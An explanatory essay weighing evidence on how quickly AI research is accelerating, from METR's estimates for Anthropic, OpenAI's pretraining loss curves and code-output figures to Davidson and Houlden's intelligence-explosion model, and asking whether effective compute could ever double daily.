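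METR concludes that the models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, twice the earlier pace means that effective compute doubles every 55 days. Progress would have to speed up another 55-fold for it to double every day.

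The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user shows that the same scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Unlike a lasting increase in the growth rate, a jump from a larger model doesn't make the next improvement arrive sooner.

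In an earlier speedup, the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's comparison period starts, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links this to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, although one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. So progress can speed up sharply when developers find a productive new method, even if AI does little of the research.

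Going from twice the earlier pace to 110 times that pace would require nearly six more doublings. If each took 18 months, roughly the gap between the changes in April 2024 and October 2025, all of them would take almost nine years. Two changes are far too few to establish such a trend, and the gaps between doublings would shrink if AI increasingly drove the acceleration.

METR thinks AI already drives most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The true acceleration could be smaller, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth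 rates seem to have risen again recently.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

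### Does eight times as much code mean faster research?

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure than METR did. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a company doesn't develop better models 12 times as fast just because each employee does 12 times as much work.

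Code provides a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. People disagree about how much this says about research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. One simple way to estimate the effect is

researcher output = (useful code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

overall progress = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

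The first line assumes that coding and other work matter equally, and the second that research depends on chips almost as much as on people. If other work and computing stay the same, the results are:

| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code | Researcher output | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI needs 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
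| Half of what remains is also worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

Both doubts are reasonable. AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and when code is easy to produce, people build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. A lot of a company's code also goes into products rather than research. But the table leaves out AI's help with ideas, writing and analyzing experiments.

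Even the most generous row falls far short of the speed-up required for a takeoff in days. By the same formulas, researchers would have to produce about 26 million times as much useful code for code alone to speed up overall progress 110-fold. Other work and computing would limit progress long before that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks when working alone. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

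Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on test results greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can handle. His argument is a good reason not to apply METR's twofold estimate to all of Anthropic's research, since METR limits it to well-specified tasks. It is weaker evidence that real progress is slow, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

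### Why a sevenfold steeper curve isn't sevenfold progress

A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), contains a larger number. It fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

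The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7 (assuming natural logarithms), the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.2. So perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 14% a year after it.

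Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns later, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is improving its models seven times as fast and Anthropic only twice as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of o3, which scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with roughly the same loss. At the rate of 29 points a year that dprkay uses for Anthropic's recent models, that gap equals about nine months of progress, none of which appears in the loss curve. Because loss was falling slowly while OpenAI made its gains elsewhere, even a moderate later improvement in pretraining looks very large by comparison.

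Loss doesn't convert directly into effective compute either. In common scaling laws, each doubling of compute removes a fixed percentage of the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. If that percentage is 5%, a doubling lowers loss by 0.015 when the gap is 0.3, but by only 0.0075 when the gap is 0.15. So for loss to keep falling at the same speed, effective compute has to grow faster and faster. Without knowing the lowest possible loss, we can't tell whether a loss curve seven times as steep means effective compute is growing more or less than seven times as fast.

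The change in slope may also reflect a backlog. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and used computing power it already had. On METR's lines, loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months after February 2026. Averaged over those months and the two years before them, the fall was about 0.059 a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of seven times.

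OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but mentions one possible cause, a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress.

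Even if the steeper curve is taken at face value, loss would take months to fall from one notable level to the next. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Jakub Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At a decline of 0.156 a year, loss would reach that range in about five or six months. To reach it in a day, loss would have to fall 140 to 190 times as fast.

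### How much progress could fit into a year?

Measurements of the present can't rule out a much faster future, so forecasters have to model what happens once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check what the AI is doing. Their results depend mainly on three quantities:

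- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast when this AI starts work, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research effort, r.** They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and think progress will probably accelerate at first.
- **The room for improvement.** Software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

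Evidence for the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. They estimated that such AI would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. The average rose to 14 when they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, so these estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research with the efficiency gains that followed. For example, if total research on some kind of software doubled twice while its efficiency doubled three times, r would be 1.5. Epoch AI's estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields. Davidson and Houlden adjust such estimates because AI researchers would share a fixed stock of chips but would also become more intelligent.

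They then run many simulations with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The fastest outcome in the table is ten years of progress in four months. That averages 30 times the recent pace, or one doubling every 3.7 days, which is still slower than one doubling a day. Davidson and Houlden give this outcome about a 10% chance.

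They also conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. This limit applies to the average, not to peak speed. Their highest estimate of how much software can improve equals 16 years of progress at tenfold growth a year, so software alone couldn't deliver 30 years of progress in one year, even if all of that improvement happened within a week.

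Their formula for the length of each doubling gives a better idea of the peak:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The value of p, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days. In the model, r falls a little after every doubling and reaches zero when no improvements are left. If r starts at 1.2 and software can become 10^11 times as efficient, r falls below 1 after about six doublings, and progress then slows. Even if p is 1, no doubling takes less than about a week.

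At the fast end of the ranges, the initial speed-up is 32, r starts at 3.6, there is room for a 10^16-fold gain and p is 1. The first doubling then takes less than three days and the fourth takes about 15 hours. So the model allows doublings within hours, but only when several uncertain quantities are all near their most favourable values.

### From a tenfold speed-up to a doubling every day

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which come from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. Effective compute would then double every 11 days.

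Under the growth equation, going from there to a doubling every day would take less than two months. The speed of growth in that equation is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity. If progress becomes ten times as fast after 18 months, nine-tenths of the total time has passed, so the total is 20 months. Progress becomes 110 times as fast, enough for a doubling every day, when 1/110 of the total is left, which is five or six days before the end.

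But software would have to improve enormously along the way, especially at the lower values of r. If AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, the gains needed would be:

| r | Gain before progress is 10 times as fast | Gain before progress is 110 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 million-fold | 1.8 trillion-fold |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 1.3 million-fold |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 20,000-fold |

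Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits. If r is 1.2, software would reach those limits before effective compute was doubling daily, but if r is 1.9, it would reach that speed while still far from them. Both values lie within the range that Chan and colleagues cite, so we can't tell from existing estimates whether effective compute would ever double within days during a software intelligence explosion. An initial speed-up would reduce the efficiency gains needed to reach that pace, while a shortage of chips or long training runs would slow progress.

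### Unlikely at the start, conceivable near the end

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill write that a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense "now seems very unlikely" because computing power would limit progress, training a new model takes about three months, and takeoff lasts months in an earlier model even with very aggressive assumptions. They add that the latest language models are arguably already at human level by the standards of Bostrom's time, yet superintelligence hasn't followed.

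Developers could shorten training runs considerably or improve an existing model through post-training, which weakens the training argument. The point about human level is stronger if we apply Bostrom's definition literally. He defines takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult, and in late 2022 the best models passed average people on one scale of technical and scientific tests. If takeoff began then, it has already lasted about four years and can no longer be fast. But tests of this kind don't cover everything an ordinary adult can do, and if current models still lack some important human ability, Bostrom's definition would allow a later start.

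The same paper also concludes that effective compute might conceivably double every day or so. This is a theoretical maximum that progress might reach late in an intelligence explosion, after many slower doublings.

The argument for software relies on post-training techniques that developers could add and test in a day. A single technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute provides more than two doublings, but such gains would eventually run out.

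One argument that chip production could become very fast uses fruit flies. A fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. At that rate, the number of fly brains doubles every 1.2 days. Machines that build other machines might one day match this. However, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and chips that can may take longer to make. The comparison shows that physics allows complex computing devices to be copied very quickly, but not that anyone could build a chip industry that does so.

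### Who still expects days, and who distrusts the models?

Some forecasts include speeds beyond a daily doubling. The research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, estimates that a large number of AI systems better than the best human researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast. At that rate, a doubling that used to take three months would take about five hours. The research estimates only a fivefold speed-up for AI that codes better than people but has no better judgement about research. The higher figure therefore depends on how much AI with better judgement could save by running smaller, better-chosen experiments. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

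Others expect a fast takeoff because they think AI will change in kind. *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, suggests that a simple and much more powerful form of intelligence is still undiscovered. We can't use Davidson and Houlden's model to test this, because it assumes that progress follows smooth trends and leaves out radical new approaches. They acknowledge that this makes them underestimate both very fast outcomes and outcomes in which today's methods stop working. But people who expect an undiscovered method to produce a takeoff within days have no measurements of how fast that method would work.

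Sceptics think even the moderate forecasts go too far. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient. If they are right, efficiency would double only three or four times, and progress would end long before superintelligence, however quickly those doublings came. Naam objects more to the method, and wants forecasters to rely on records of what AI does inside companies instead of extrapolating trends in test results.

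Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their caution seems justified. If p is 1, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last when r is 0.4, but only 0.6 times as long when r is 3.6, so progress could quickly slow down or speed up depending on r.

Better data could narrow the estimates of r, which depend on how AI companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders now have to guess these figures, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report them.
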